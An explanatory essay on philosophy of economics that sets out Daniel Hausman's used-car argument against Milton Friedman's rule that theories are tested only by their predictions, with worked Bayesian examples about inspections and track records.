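# The look-under-the-hood argument for testing a theory's assumptions directly

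## Friedman's rule that theories are judged by their predictions

The look-under-the-hood argument holds that a person who wants only accurate predictions from a theory still has reason to check whether its assumptions are true, much as a buyer who wants only reliable driving from a used car still has reason to open the hood. The philosopher Daniel Hausman published it in 1992 as a reply to the economist Milton Friedman (1912–2006), who had argued in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) that false assumptions do not count against a theory whose predictions succeed. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, an anthology that reprints both essays, calls Friedman's the most influential methodological tract of modern times, and it may also be the only essay on method that most economists have read.

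### Assumptions that everyone knows to be false

Economists derive their predictions about markets from general statements about people and firms. In *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, the philosopher Marcos Picchio calls such a statement an "assumption" when it serves as an axiom of the theory. The standard example is "Firms maximize profits." Economists also assume that goods are infinitely divisible and that people always prefer a larger bundle of goods to a smaller one. In some models, they assume that everyone knows the price of every present and future good in every market. All of these assumptions are false as universal statements. Picchio notes, for example, that business owners seek profits, but not single-mindedly.

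A firm that maximizes profits expands its output until marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals marginal revenue, the income from selling it. To do this deliberately, its managers would have to know what their costs and sales would be under every course of action open to them. Friedman freely granted that businessmen do not solve the equations that economists write for them.

Economists had an older way of justifying their use of such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, mainstream economists followed John Stuart Mill's account of method, published in 1836, for well over a century. Mill held that an economist should first establish the laws of the main causes in simple settings, where few other causes interfere, and then deduce what those causes do in combination. He compared this to how astronomers learn the law of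 gravitation from the planets and then use it to work out the tides. The predictions are rough because the theory leaves out minor causes, so a failed prediction is only weak evidence against the basic laws. This defence works only if there is good independent evidence for those laws. In the late 1930s and the 1940s, several economists looked for that evidence by studying how firms make decisions, and their reports cast doubt on profit maximization. Terence Hutchison, who knew the philosophy of science of his day, denounced pure economic theory as unscientific in 1938.

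Friedman could have disputed the findings. He argued instead that they had no bearing on the theory.

### Prediction as the goal and as the test

Friedman's 1953 essay is about positive economics, the study of what is rather than what ought to be. He writes that its ultimate goal, like that of any other positive science, is a theory that yields valid and meaningful predictions about phenomena not yet observed. These phenomena can include past events. A theory may imply that something happened in 1906, for example, and a search of the records can then confirm or contradict it.

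Friedman cared so much about prediction partly because he thought disagreements about economic policy come mostly from different forecasts and only rarely from different values. For example, supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want workers to earn a living wage. They disagree about how many people the law would put out of work, which better economics could in principle settle.

Friedman held that evidence can never prove a theory. Economists should reject a theory when experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than it contradicts a rival's, and they may place great confidence in one that has survived many chances of contradiction. Many scientists would say something close to this, but Friedman's distinctive step is to restrict which predictions matter. He wrote that a test is relevant only if the facts it checks are about "the class of phenomena the hypothesis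 is designed to explain", which are the theory's target phenomena. For the theory that firms maximize profits, these are market prices and quantities. Under this restriction, which Picchio calls the relevance criterion, only evidence about the target phenomena bears on whether to accept a theory.

Friedman answered the complaint that a theory's assumptions are unrealistic by saying that they always are. A complete description of the wheat market would have to include the color of each trader's eyes, and nobody could use it. He argued that an important theory explains much by little, so it must leave out nearly everything about the situation, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. He added that false assumptions do not make a theory important. He thought we should ask whether the assumptions are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand.

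His main illustration of how to answer that question comes from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. For a fall from a roof 64 feet high, the formula gives two seconds. A compact ball dropped from the roof takes very nearly that long, although it falls through air at a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather takes much longer. The air pressure is the same for both, so the only way to find out whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to apply is to time the fall. Friedman concluded that testing a theory by its assumptions and testing it by its predictions, which seem to be separate procedures, are really the same one.

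Friedman argued that firms behave *as if* they knew their costs and demand and maximized their returns, just as a ball falls as if there were no air. He supported this with two further examples, the leaves on a tree and an expert billiard player. He was confident in the hypothesis partly because of a kind of natural selection. Whether a businessman acts from habit, chance or something else, his firm prospers when his decisions match those of a profit maximizer and loses resources when they do not, so the firms that remain will tend to look like maximizers. He gave more weight to the fact that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems and its implications had repeatedly gone uncontradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was very hard to document.

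### What counts as a test of profit maximization

A cigarette tax illustrates the rule. Suppose a pack costs 2 dollars to make, however many a firm makes, and many firms compete to sell identical packs, so the price is also 2 dollars. The government then imposes a tax of 50 cents a pack. Firms cut output if the price is below 2.50, because they lose money on each pack, and produce more if it is above 2.50, because each extra pack adds to their profit. The price therefore settles at 2.50, and firms produce as many packs as smokers will buy at that price. If the cost of a pack rises with output, the price goes up by less than the tax, because packs cost less to make when firms produce fewer of them.

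These are predictions about price and output, which Friedman considered the right kind of thing to check. He suggested that an economist would get broadly correct results about a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax by assuming that the manufacturers were perfect competitors selling an identical product. That assumption was obviously false, since smokers cared a good deal about brands.

The same test can also count against the theory, as in an example Friedman gave. During the Second World War, the American government capped the price of cigarettes. He reasoned that costs must have risen, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes at the capped price. Instead, manufacturers produced substantially more while largely keeping to the legal price. Friedman thought each firm wanted to keep its market share and protect its brand name, especially since the excess-profits tax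 shifted much of the expense to the government. He concluded that economists cannot treat the firms as perfect competitors for that problem. The assumption was equally false as a description of the industry in both cases, but he rejected it only in the one where its predictions failed.

Friedman did not accept managers' descriptions of their own decisions as a test of a theory. A businessman may say that he sets his price at average cost. Friedman compared testing economic theory by such answers to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He allowed that questionnaires can suggest new hypotheses, but called them "almost entirely useless" for testing existing ones.

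Which facts a hypothesis must predict depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Friedman's example is basing-point pricing, a system in which sellers quote delivered prices as though every shipment started from the same agreed place. An economist who wants to predict when an industry will adopt the system can assume that its firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly, and then check the prediction against the industries that adopted it. What the executives wrote to one another does not matter for this purpose. But for a government lawyer deciding which firms to prosecute for conspiracy, letters and memorandums are the facts that a useful hypothesis must predict. Friedman warned that a hypothesis that succeeds at the economist's task may not succeed at the lawyer's.

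### Why this is narrower than ordinary instrumentalism

Philosophers usually class Friedman as an instrumentalist, someone who holds that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true. Scientific realists, who oppose this view, want true theories that explain what happens, but they can also use false ones. For example, navigators kept using Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy for centuries after astronomers had refuted it.

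Friedman showed little interest in explanation and often put the word "explain" in quotation marks. Picchio traces this attitude to a remark about taxes early in the essay. If the price of a good rises by exactly the amount of a new tax, the sellers may be competing firms with constant unit costs. But unit costs may instead vary with output while demand or supply happens to shift by the right amount, or the seller may be a monopolist facing a demand curve of one particular shape. Further evidence can rule out some of these hypotheses, but Friedman held that an infinite number will always fit the available facts. The choice among them is then partly arbitrary, guided by simplicity and by how much further prediction and research each makes possible. On Picchio's reading, Friedman inferred that scientists can never know whether they have found the real explanation and should concentrate on prediction.

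All this would make him an instrumentalist of a familiar kind. The difference lies in how many of a theory's predictions have to come out right. The economist Herbert Simon, in a comment that Hausman also reprints, divided the theory of the firm into three propositions:

- X: businessmen desire to maximize profits.
- Y: businessmen can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course.
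- Z: prices and quantities on the market are those that maximize the profits of the firms in it.

Only Z is about the target phenomena, but X and Y also have observable consequences, including what managers will answer when an economist asks how they set a price. Hausman points out that the results of such surveys are as much predictions of the theory as market prices are. An ordinary instrumentalist counts every observable consequence of a theory, and so would have to count contrary answers from managers against this one. Friedman would not count them; in Simon's summary, he held that it does not matter if X and Y are false, provided Z is true.

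Hausman called the two standards narrow predictive success, which requires correct predictions only about the target phenomena, and wide predictive success, which requires them about everything the theory implies, including the behavior of individual people and firms. A theory of the firm that forecasts prices well but is wrong about how managers behave has only narrow success. Friedman held that economics aims only at narrow success, which is why Picchio calls his position an "off-brand" instrumentalism.

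Economists adopted this strict view, but scholars still dispute whether Friedman himself held it. The philosopher Uskali Mäki has read the essay as realist. Friedman also concedes, in a part of the essay he added in a later draft, that assumptions can supply indirect evidence about a theory.

### Why economists welcomed the rule

Friedman's rule appealed to economists because it let them admit that their assumptions were false, an old charge that was hard to deny, and carry on. As long as their predictions about markets held up, they could set aside the surveys of firms, ignore the fact that people do not always prefer more goods to fewer, and keep models in which everyone knows all future prices. The rule also suited people who worked on policy. Finance ministry officials considering a cigarette tax want to know what will happen to the price and to sales, and have little use for an account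 of how tobacco executives think.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman's rule was also convenient because it left almost no evidence that could count against economists' fundamental theory. Economists can seldom run experiments on whole markets, and many causes act on a market at once, so they could blame a failed forecast on some cause outside the model. The relevance criterion had already excluded evidence about individual people and firms. Economists might therefore discard a detailed model but keep the assumption that firms maximize profits.

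Friedman stood by the essay. In his Nobel lecture, published in 1977, he argued that economics is a positive science and referred readers to the essay for the methodological argument.

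## Hausman's used-car argument, step by step

Philosophers mostly criticized Friedman's essay, but economists kept following it. In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), a paper of about four pages, Hausman suggested that this was because the critics had missed an argument in the essay that economists found persuasive. He reconstructed that argument to refute it, and left aside what Friedman meant.

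### From the goal of a theory to the test of a theory

The reconstruction has three steps. Hausman set beside it an argument about used cars that has the same form.

| Step | Theories | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A good hypothesis correctly predicts its target phenomena. | A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. |
| 2 | So the only test of a hypothesis is whether it correctly predicts its target phenomena. | So the only test of a used car is whether it drives safely, economically and comfortably. |
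| 3 | So no other fact about a hypothesis matters when we assess it, including whether its assumptions are realistic. | So nothing a mechanic finds under the hood matters when we assess the car. |

In both columns, step 3 follows trivially from step 2. But nobody who has shopped for a used car believes step 3 about cars, so the mistake must be in the move from step 1 to step 2.

Step 1 states what makes a car good, while step 2 is about how a buyer can find out whether a car is good. A good climbing rope, for example, is one that holds a climber who falls, but climbers can get evidence of whether a rope is good without a fall, by running it through their hands to feel for damage. Similarly, a theory of the firm might be good only because it predicts prices correctly, and an economist might still use facts other than prices to learn how well it will predict them.

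When Hausman restated the argument in 2023, he added the premise that if a good car is one that drives reliably, then a road test is the only relevant test. The earlier version was invalid because step 2 did not follow from step 1. The added premise makes the argument valid, but the premise is false. The diagnosis is the same, but it is now easier to see which premise Friedman's followers would have to defend.

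Hausman granted step 1 in this paper for the sake of argument. He thinks that science has goals besides narrow predictive success, and he wrote that he would contest Friedman's view of its goals on another occasion. An economist who cares only about forecasting prices could dismiss a critic who wants theories to be true or to explain things. Hausman's argument is meant to give that economist a reason to check his assumptions anyway.

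### Why a road test is not enough

Someone who accepts step 2 about cars must suppose that a road test settles how the car will perform in the future. Hausman agreed that if it did, there would be no point in opening the hood. He imagined a check of everything the car will ever do. If such a check were possible and cheap, a buyer could learn everything he cares about from it and would have no reason to inspect the engine. But a real road test is a small sample of the car's performance. A half-hour drive on a dry afternoon gives a buyer little idea of how the car will start in January.

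Similarly, an economist who could check every prediction a theory will ever make about its target phenomena would have no reason to look at its assumptions. He would have no use for the theory either, because we want theories for cases where we do not yet know whether their predictions are correct. The finance ministry, for example, asks for a forecast of cigarette prices because it has not yet raised the tax.

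Hausman also compared a theory to a computer program, whose code can still be worth studying after the program has worked a few times. He developed the comparison in *Problems with Realism in Economics* (1998). Someone who could run every possible calculation and found them all correct would learn nothing more by studying the algorithm, the procedure that the program follows. Since nobody can do this, someone who studies the algorithm may find further reason to trust the program, or grounds to expect particular kinds of mistakes.

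Suppose a bank's program works out customers' ages from the last two digits of their birth years. It could be right about every customer for decades, and the bank's records would show no sign of a problem. But anyone who reads the code can see, before any customer turns 100, that the program will get the first such customer's age wrong.

### New uses and breakdowns

Hausman thought inspection matters most when we want to use a car or a theory in new circumstances, or when it has broken down.

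A track record reflects the circumstances in which it was collected. Suppose economists have accurately forecast the effects of several federal cigarette taxes using a model in which smokers can't avoid the tax. City officials then want to use the same model for a city tax, but smokers in the city can drive to a suburb to buy cigarettes. An economist who checks the assumption will notice this before the council votes, while one who looks only at past forecasts will find out when sales in the city fall by much more than he predicted.

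When a car breaks down, its owner knows that something is wrong but not which part to replace. An economist whose forecast fails is in the same position, because he derived it from several assumptions together. If the price of cigarettes does not rise by the full amount of a new tax, the cost of a pack may vary with output, a few firms may dominate the market, or managers may care about something other than profit. He cannot tell from the price alone which assumption to change, so he has to look at the industry.

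When wartime cigarette production contradicted the model of perfect competition, Friedman himself looked at what the firms wanted to make sense of the failure. In a footnote, he dismissed questionnaires as tests but allowed that they may be extremely valuable for understanding such failures. Hausman quoted the footnote as a case of "inconsistent good sense". If managers' motives can help an economist choose a better hypothesis after a failure, it is hard to see why they could not help him assess the original one beforehand.

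In 2023 Hausman put the point more strongly, writing that if economists did not assess their assumptions, revising theories would be hopelessly inefficient and applying them to new circumstances would be nothing but guesswork. The first claim is fair, but the second goes further than the comparison with cars can support. A buyer can tell without opening the hood that a car that has run well in Ohio will probably run well in Indiana. Past success becomes a poorer guide as the new circumstances differ more from the old ones, and an inspection can help us tell which differences matter.

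### What the mechanic has to judge

Hausman asked for a "sensible mechanic", who can judge how well each part of a used car is likely to do its job. A mechanic who reported only that the parts were used and imperfect would not be worth paying. Assessing a theory's assumptions likewise means judging whether each is close enough to the truth, and whether its falsehood is likely to matter for the purpose at hand.

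Some defects do not matter, which Hausman called the grain of truth in Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions. A broken air conditioner makes no difference to how a car performs in Alaska. Similarly, economists assume that goods are infinitely divisible. This is false of wheat, but it does no harm in a theory of markets for basic grains, because a buyer can get very nearly any quantity he wants. The same assumption might do a good deal of harm in a theory of the market for airliners, since no airline can buy a tenth of one.

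Friedman, like Hausman, asked only for approximations that are good enough for the purpose at hand, but the two disagree about what evidence can show that an approximation is good enough. Friedman admitted only predictions about the target phenomena, whereas Hausman held that all of a theory's predictions bear on the question. On Hausman's view, an economist may conclude that assuming divisibility is harmless for wheat by looking at how merchants sell it, before forecasting any prices.

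### How the track record affects the value of an inspection

Hausman added three qualifications. One is that we sometimes know a great deal about a car's past performance. If a friend's old Mustang has run without trouble for seven years, an inspection matters less than it would for a car we have driven once around the block. How much less depends on how likely a car with a serious fault would be to last seven years. Hausman thought an inspection would still be sensible if the car broke down or its owner had a new use in mind.

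Another difference is that an engine that was sound in 1985 may be worn by 1992, while a theory's statements stay the same. Old successes might therefore seem a better guide for theories than for cars. Hausman replied that economists often do not know the fundamental laws of their subject or the conditions under which their generalizations hold. Those conditions can change without anyone noticing, and a generalization is then as likely to fail as a machine.

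Finally, a road test is easier to interpret than an econometric study, a point Hausman credited to the economist Erkki Koskela. A driver can tell when the brakes have failed, but an economist whose forecast fails may be unsure whether the theory was wrong, the data were bad, or some outside event interfered. Hausman concluded that the difficulty of testing economic theories makes it even more necessary to look under the hood.

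Other critics doubted that economic theory had passed its road test. Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, pointed out that nobody had observed whether firms charge the prices and produce the quantities that maximize their profits. He could not imagine how anyone would check, since an economist could no more work out the best price and quantity than the firm could. Friedman's argument from natural selection did not help, because nobody could identify the profit maximizers to see whether they were the firms that survived. Simon concluded that if the theory of markets was valid, it had to be because it followed from true statements about businessmen, which made evidence about businessmen indispensable.

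The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg made a related complaint in 1992, the same year as Hausman's paper. According to Picchio, Rosenberg argued that Friedman had attacked a straw man. Critics objected to unrealistic assumptions because they thought the theory predicted badly and hoped that better assumptions would improve it, not because they were devoted to some philosophy of science. Friedman took the theory's predictive success for granted, which was what they disputed. Rosenberg also held that economists had not made their predictions more accurate over time, and he concluded that economics is not an empirical science. One can reject that conclusion and still accept his explanation that critics questioned the assumptions to improve the theory, much as the owner of a car that keeps stalling opens the hood to get it running.

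### Diagnosis and the search for causes

In the used-car argument, Hausman argues that a theory's assumptions are worth checking because they are evidence of how well the theory will predict. He later went further, in a 2001 paper on explanation and diagnosis, and said that Friedman's own practical goals should have made him interested in explanation, which Friedman had treated as no part of an economist's job.

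Hausman illustrated the difference between prediction and control with a barometer and a hammer. A barometer helps people anticipate the weather, while a hammer helps them act. Nobody can bring on sunshine by pushing the barometer's needle to "fair". Hausman wrote that we need only stable correlations to predict events, but to control them we need to know what causes what. A correlation may hold for years and then break down when a government tries to use it.

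Friedman wanted economics to be useful for policy. A ministry that raises the cigarette tax, for example, needs to know what the tax will cause. Hausman inferred that Friedman was committed to searching for causes, even though he named prediction as the goal. Hausman used "diagnosis" to mean finding out why a theory or model succeeds or fails, so that we can tell whether it will do so again.

This conclusion is stronger than the one from 1992, and Hausman needed a stronger premise for it. Someone who doubts that economists can discover causes will reject the account of diagnosis but can still accept that a false assumption is a warning, just as a buyer who doesn't know how an engine works can take a puddle of oil under it as a bad sign.

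### Whether Friedman argued this way

Friedman's defenders can reply that he never held the view in step 2. In the fourth section of the 1953 essay, he wrote that when a hypothesis succeeds with one class of phenomena, we may have more confidence that it will succeed with another. How much more depends on "how closely related we judge the two classes of phenomena to be". He also admitted that economists may have to judge a hypothesis on whatever evidence they have, before any satisfactory test is available.

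The essay's history helps to explain these passages. J. Daniel Hammond, who worked on the surviving drafts, found one from about the summer of 1948 and another from about the autumn of 1952. Picchio reports that the section on indirect evidence is entirely new in the second draft, and that Hammond traces its more moderate position to criticisms by the economists Arthur Burns and George Stigler. Friedman seems to have added the concessions to answer his colleagues without rewriting the earlier sections to match.

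Other readers think that Friedman looked for causes all along. In *Milton Friedman's Stance*, the economist Kevin Hoover (2004) describes Friedman's method as "causal realism". Hoover later drew on Friedman and Anna Schwartz's monetary history of the United States, in which they tried to identify the mechanisms behind events. Picchio agrees with Hoover about Friedman's practice as an economist but hesitates to read the essay that way.

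In a note on the passage about indirect tests, Hausman observed that Friedman still gave little weight to predictions about remote phenomena and clearly thought indirect tests were much weaker than direct ones. He also conceded that step 2 overstates Friedman's position. But the passage weakens the relevance criterion more than Hausman's note suggests. If a theory's success with one class of facts should raise our confidence about a related class, then by the rules of probability its failure with the first class should lower that confidence. A manager's decisions about prices are closely related to prices, so evidence about those decisions is relevant, though Friedman could still say it was weak.

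Hausman's reply therefore applies fully to the strict rule that economists took from the essay. Friedman's position in the fourth section is more moderate, and there he and Hausman still disagree about how much weight to give the evidence.

### Whether an inspection is only more prediction

An instrumentalist might say that Hausman has only asked for more predictions. The theory predicts how managers will answer a survey, so on this view an economist who surveys them is extending the road test rather than looking under the hood.

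Hausman accepted the premise that the difference between a theory's assumptions and its implications is superficial. He wrote that this is because a theory trivially implies its own assumptions, and economists can often restate it with different ones.

The comparison with cars still holds. A mechanic who measures the pressure in a cylinder is also observing performance, but only that of a part. The buyer wants to know the pressure only because the same cylinder will have to get him up a hill. Likewise, evidence about managers bears on prices to the extent that economists use the same statement about managers to derive the prices. A false implication that has no such connection with the target phenomena may have no bearing on them, just as a fault in the radio may have no bearing on how the car drives.

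### Whether economics has a competent mechanic

Mechanics know that a worn brake pad is more serious than a worn seat because they have seen what happens to many cars with each. Economists have no comparable experience with assumptions. They know that businessmen do not solve equations, but not how much this will distort a forecast of cigarette prices. Friedman could say that an economist will find out only by making the forecast, just as we time a falling ball to learn whether air resistance matters.

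This objection limits what Hausman can claim. He wrote that economists do look under the hoods of their theories, but he did not show that they can reliably tell a serious defect from a harmless one. If they can't, discovering a false assumption should change their confidence in a theory very little. To show that a particular economist can tell the difference, we would need a record of his past judgments and of how those theories turned out.

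The difficulty is smaller for some assumptions than for others. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, argued that the objections to Friedman's position depend on the kind of assumption. He set apart "auxiliary" assumptions, which concern the environment of a test. The assumption that smokers have no untaxed cigarettes within reach is auxiliary. We can see that a city tax will work differently if that assumption is false without a deep theory of human behavior. We need much more knowledge to predict what happens when managers fail to maximize profits, because they might fall short in many ways, some of which would leave prices almost unchanged.

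### What there is to learn about assumptions known to be false

Friedman freely admitted that economists' assumptions are false, so it can seem that looking under the hood would only confirm what he had conceded.

Simon offered part of an answer with what he called the principle of continuity of approximation: if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the conclusions that follow from those assumptions will be approximately correct. A physicist already knows that air is not a vacuum, but needs to know how much it slows a particular object. Simon complained that the usual statistical tests were of little help because they assess whether a deviation from the theory is likely to be due to chance, not whether it is too big to tolerate.

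The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size, as a series of experiments that Hausman has discussed at length shows. Economists assume that a person who prefers one bet to another will also put a higher price on it. No sensible economist thinks that this holds without exception. In 1971, however, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted that people would depart from it in a particular direction. They offered pairs of bets such as these:

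- A safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- A long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to attend mainly to the chance of winning when they chose between bets, and mainly to the size of the prize when they set a price. They therefore expected many people to choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In their first experiment, nearly three quarters of the subjects priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet. Few chose the long shot and priced the safe bet higher. The psychologists later got similar results in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money.

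In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments designed to discredit these findings as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even when they varied the stakes, let people say they had no preference, and controlled for possible changes in people's attitude to risk as they won money.

In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tried to find out which assumption was wrong. The obvious candidate was transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They added a choice between the bets and a fixed sum of money, which let them tell intransitive preferences from mistakes in pricing. They attributed only about 10 percent of the reversals to failures of transitivity and 65 percent to overpricing of the long shot. For the most part, people had consistent preferences but stated prices that did not match them.

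So the researchers learned not only that people are sometimes inconsistent, but also which way they err and which assumption an economist would have to replace. But they had studied individuals choosing between bets. To show that the discovery improves forecasts of market prices, someone would have to make those forecasts. Grether and Plott kept the standard theory, arguing that no alternative covered as wide a range of phenomena.

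### Whether instrumentalism survives

The philosopher Julian Reiss (2012), in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics*, defends instrumentalism against realism. He starts from the observation that all models are false, which he argues is hard to reconcile with the realist's aim of truth, even partial or approximate truth. He then gives three arguments for instrumentalism: truth is redundant once we have usefulness, there is "something disturbing about causal structure", and it is better to do what one can than to pursue the unattainable.

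Hausman can accept the first of these. He granted that usefulness was the goal, and if an economist already knew that a model would be useful in every case he cared about, the truth of its assumptions would add nothing. But knowing that would require the results of the total check described earlier. Nobody has those results, so the economist has to decide whether to rely on the model before he knows how useful it will be.

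Reiss's doubts about causal structure are a greater threat to the account of diagnosis. Picchio recognizes this when he names Reiss among those the account will not convince. If economists cannot find out what causes what, they cannot diagnose a failed model in Hausman's sense. But they can still notice that models with a certain false assumption tend to fail in certain conditions, and avoid using them there.

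The warning about rainbows is good practical advice, since inspections take time and money and may turn up nothing. A ministry that needs a forecast by Friday may do best to use the model that worked last year. In 1992 Hausman also thought it made sense to use theories that work, but with caution if nobody had examined their parts or if the parts looked faulty. In 2023 he called for caution only where the risks of failure are large.

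Instrumentalism is compatible with Hausman's used-car argument, which was never meant to refute it. An economist can agree with Reiss that theories are only tools and still want to know whether a theory's assumptions are faulty. But he must give up Friedman's further claim that faulty assumptions don't matter until the theory's predictions fail.

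## How much an inspection adds to a driving record

Hausman gave no numbers for how much a long driving record reduces the value of an inspection, but a simple calculation shows what the reduction depends on. The figures in the used-car example below are invented for illustration.

### A hundred trips and a thousand trips

Suppose a used car is either sound or defective. A sound car breaks down on 0.1 percent of its trips and a defective one on 1 percent. The buyer doesn't know which kind he is looking at, so he starts by treating the two as equally likely.

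The seller's logbook shows 100 trips without a breakdown. The probability of such a record is 90 percent for a sound car (0.999¹⁰⁰) and 37 percent for a defective one (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the record is about 2.5 times as probable if the car is sound. Under Bayes' theorem, the buyer multiplies his odds that the car is sound by this likelihood ratio. His odds were 1 to 1 and are now 2.5 to 1, which is a 71 percent chance (2.5/3.5) that the car is sound.

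He then pays a mechanic, who passes 90 percent of sound cars and 10 percent of defective ones. A sound car is 9 times as likely to pass as a defective one, so a pass raises the odds that the car is sound to about 22 to 1, or 96 percent. If the mechanic rejects the car, the odds fall by a factor of 9, and the chance that it is sound drops to 22 percent.

The buyer only wants to know whether the car will break down. Going by the logbook alone, he should put the probability of a breakdown on the next trip at 0.36 percent. This falls to 0.14 percent if the mechanic passes the car and rises to 0.81 percent if the mechanic rejects it. A breakdown is almost six times as likely after a rejection as after a pass, so the inspection gives the kind of help with prediction that Hausman had in mind.

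| Evidence | Odds that the car is sound | Chance that it is sound | Chance of a breakdown on the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.55% |
| 100 clean trips | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 0.36% |
| 100 clean trips and a pass | 22 to 1 | 96% | 0.14% |
| 100 clean trips and a rejection | 1 to 3.6 | 22% | 0.81% |
| 1,000 clean trips | 8,500 to 1 | 99.99% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 clean trips and a pass | 77,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 0.10% |
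| 1,000 clean trips and a rejection | 950 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.10% |

After 1,000 clean trips, the mechanic's verdict hardly matters. A defective car has only about 4 chances in 100,000 of making that many trips without a breakdown, so the likelihood ratio is about 8,500 in favor of a sound car. Even if the mechanic rejects the car, the odds are still about 950 to 1 that it is sound, and the buyer should conclude that the mechanic has made a mistake.

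Each clean trip multiplies the odds by about 1.009, so a pass from this mechanic provides as much evidence as about 243 clean trips. A driver who makes two trips a day would need four months to collect that evidence, while the mechanic can provide it in an hour. The time saved can be enough to justify an inspection, even when further driving would eventually answer the question.

The long record is such strong evidence here because a defective car breaks down ten times as often as a sound one. If it broke down only twice as often, on 0.2 percent of trips, then 1,000 clean trips would give a likelihood ratio of just 2.7. The buyer would be 73 percent sure that the car was sound, and a passed inspection would still raise this to 96 percent.

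### Roads that the car has not driven

Now suppose the defect is in the cooling system and shows only on long climbs. On flat roads, a defective car is as reliable as a sound one, so a thousand clean trips there are equally probable for both. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, and a million such trips would not change that. If the mechanic then passes the car, the chance that it is sound rises from 50 to 90 percent, entirely because of his inspection.

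If 50 of the 1,000 trips went over the mountains, those 50 would raise the buyer's confidence only to 61 percent. The record's value depends on how many of the trips could have revealed the defect, and the logbook may not show this. The seller may have written down the date and length of each trip but not the terrain. A mechanic who finds a clogged radiator can tell the buyer that only the climbs are relevant, so inspecting a car can also help the buyer interpret its record.

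In the example of the city cigarette tax, the successful forecasts about federal taxes are like a car's trips on flat roads. They didn't test how the theory performs when smokers can avoid a tax by driving to a suburb, because no smoker could avoid a federal tax that way.

### When the mechanic has seen the logbook

Multiplying 2.5 by 9 is correct only if the record and the inspection are independent given the car's condition. That is, the mechanic must pass 10 percent of defective cars and 90 percent of sound cars, whether or not their logbooks are clean. Even then, the two will tend to agree, since a sound car is likely to do well on both.

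This assumption fails if the mechanic inspects a car less carefully after seeing a clean logbook. Suppose he passes 30 percent of the defective cars that have clean records. A pass is then only three times as likely for a sound car as for a defective one, and the buyer should be 88 percent sure that the car is sound, rather than 96 percent. If the mechanic relies entirely on the logbook, his verdict adds nothing, because the buyer has already read the logbook.

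The assumption can also fail when the mechanic is careful. Some faults are so mild that they rarely stop the car and are hard to see. Defective cars that survive many trips will mostly have such faults, so the mechanic will miss a larger share of them than of defective cars in general. His usual error rate therefore makes him look more reliable than he is on cars with long clean records.

Economists can make the same mistake as the relaxed mechanic. They count the same forecasts twice if they decide that an assumption must be nearly true because the theory has forecast well, and then cite the assumption as a further reason to trust the theory.

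### Where the mechanic's 90 percent comes from

So far we have treated the mechanic's error rates as known. To learn them, someone has to compare his verdicts with how the cars performed afterwards.

For example, suppose a mechanic inspects 200 cars and records whether each one passes. The owners then drive every car for 1,000 trips. A sound car should break down about once and a defective one about ten times, so we can use the logbooks to tell the two kinds apart fairly well. If 100 cars turn out to be sound and 100 defective, and the mechanic had passed 90 of the sound cars and 10 of the defective ones, we would estimate his pass rates at 90% for sound cars and 10% for defective ones.

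An inspection relies on the driving records of other cars, so Friedman's followers can fairly point out that performance is still the final test. But what is under the hood still matters, because the buyer has a short logbook for his own car and long ones for 200 others, and he can only find out which of those his car resembles by opening the hood.

A mechanic's record has to meet some conditions before we can rely on it:

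- **It must include enough cars.** If the mechanic had judged only 10 defective cars and passed 1, his true error rate could be as high as 45 percent, and a pass would then be only twice as probable for a sound car. With 10 passes among 100 defective cars, the error rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent, so a pass is worth a factor of somewhere between 5 and 18.
- **Someone must also drive the cars he rejects.** If their owners scrap them, nobody will find out how many were sound.
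- **The cars must resemble the one for sale, and so must the roads.** A mechanic who has proved himself on gasoline engines may be no use with an electric car. If none of the 200 owners drove in the mountains, then nobody knows how well he spots a defect that shows only there.

Economists who judge assumptions seldom build up such a record. One reason is that those who change a theory's assumptions often stop using the old theory, so we do not learn how well it would have done.

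### How many clean miles rule out a rare failure

Breakdowns are common enough that a buyer can learn about them by driving, but fatal crashes are much rarer. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a new kind of car has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, and let *F* be its chance of one on any given mile. The probability of *n* clean miles is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which for small *F* is very close to *e*^(−*nF*). The higher *F* is, the less probable the clean run. Statisticians usually rule out values that would make what they observed less than 5 percent probable, so we look for the value at which

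*e*^(−*nF*) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *nF* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, we can have 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. This means that someone who reasons this way will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the car is safe, which would depend on what we thought beforehand.

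For the used car, 100 trips without a breakdown put an upper limit of about 3 percent on the breakdown rate, which does not rule out the defective car's rate of 1 percent. A thousand such trips lower the limit to 0.3 percent, which rules out a 1 percent rate but not the 0.2 percent rate of a car with a milder defect.

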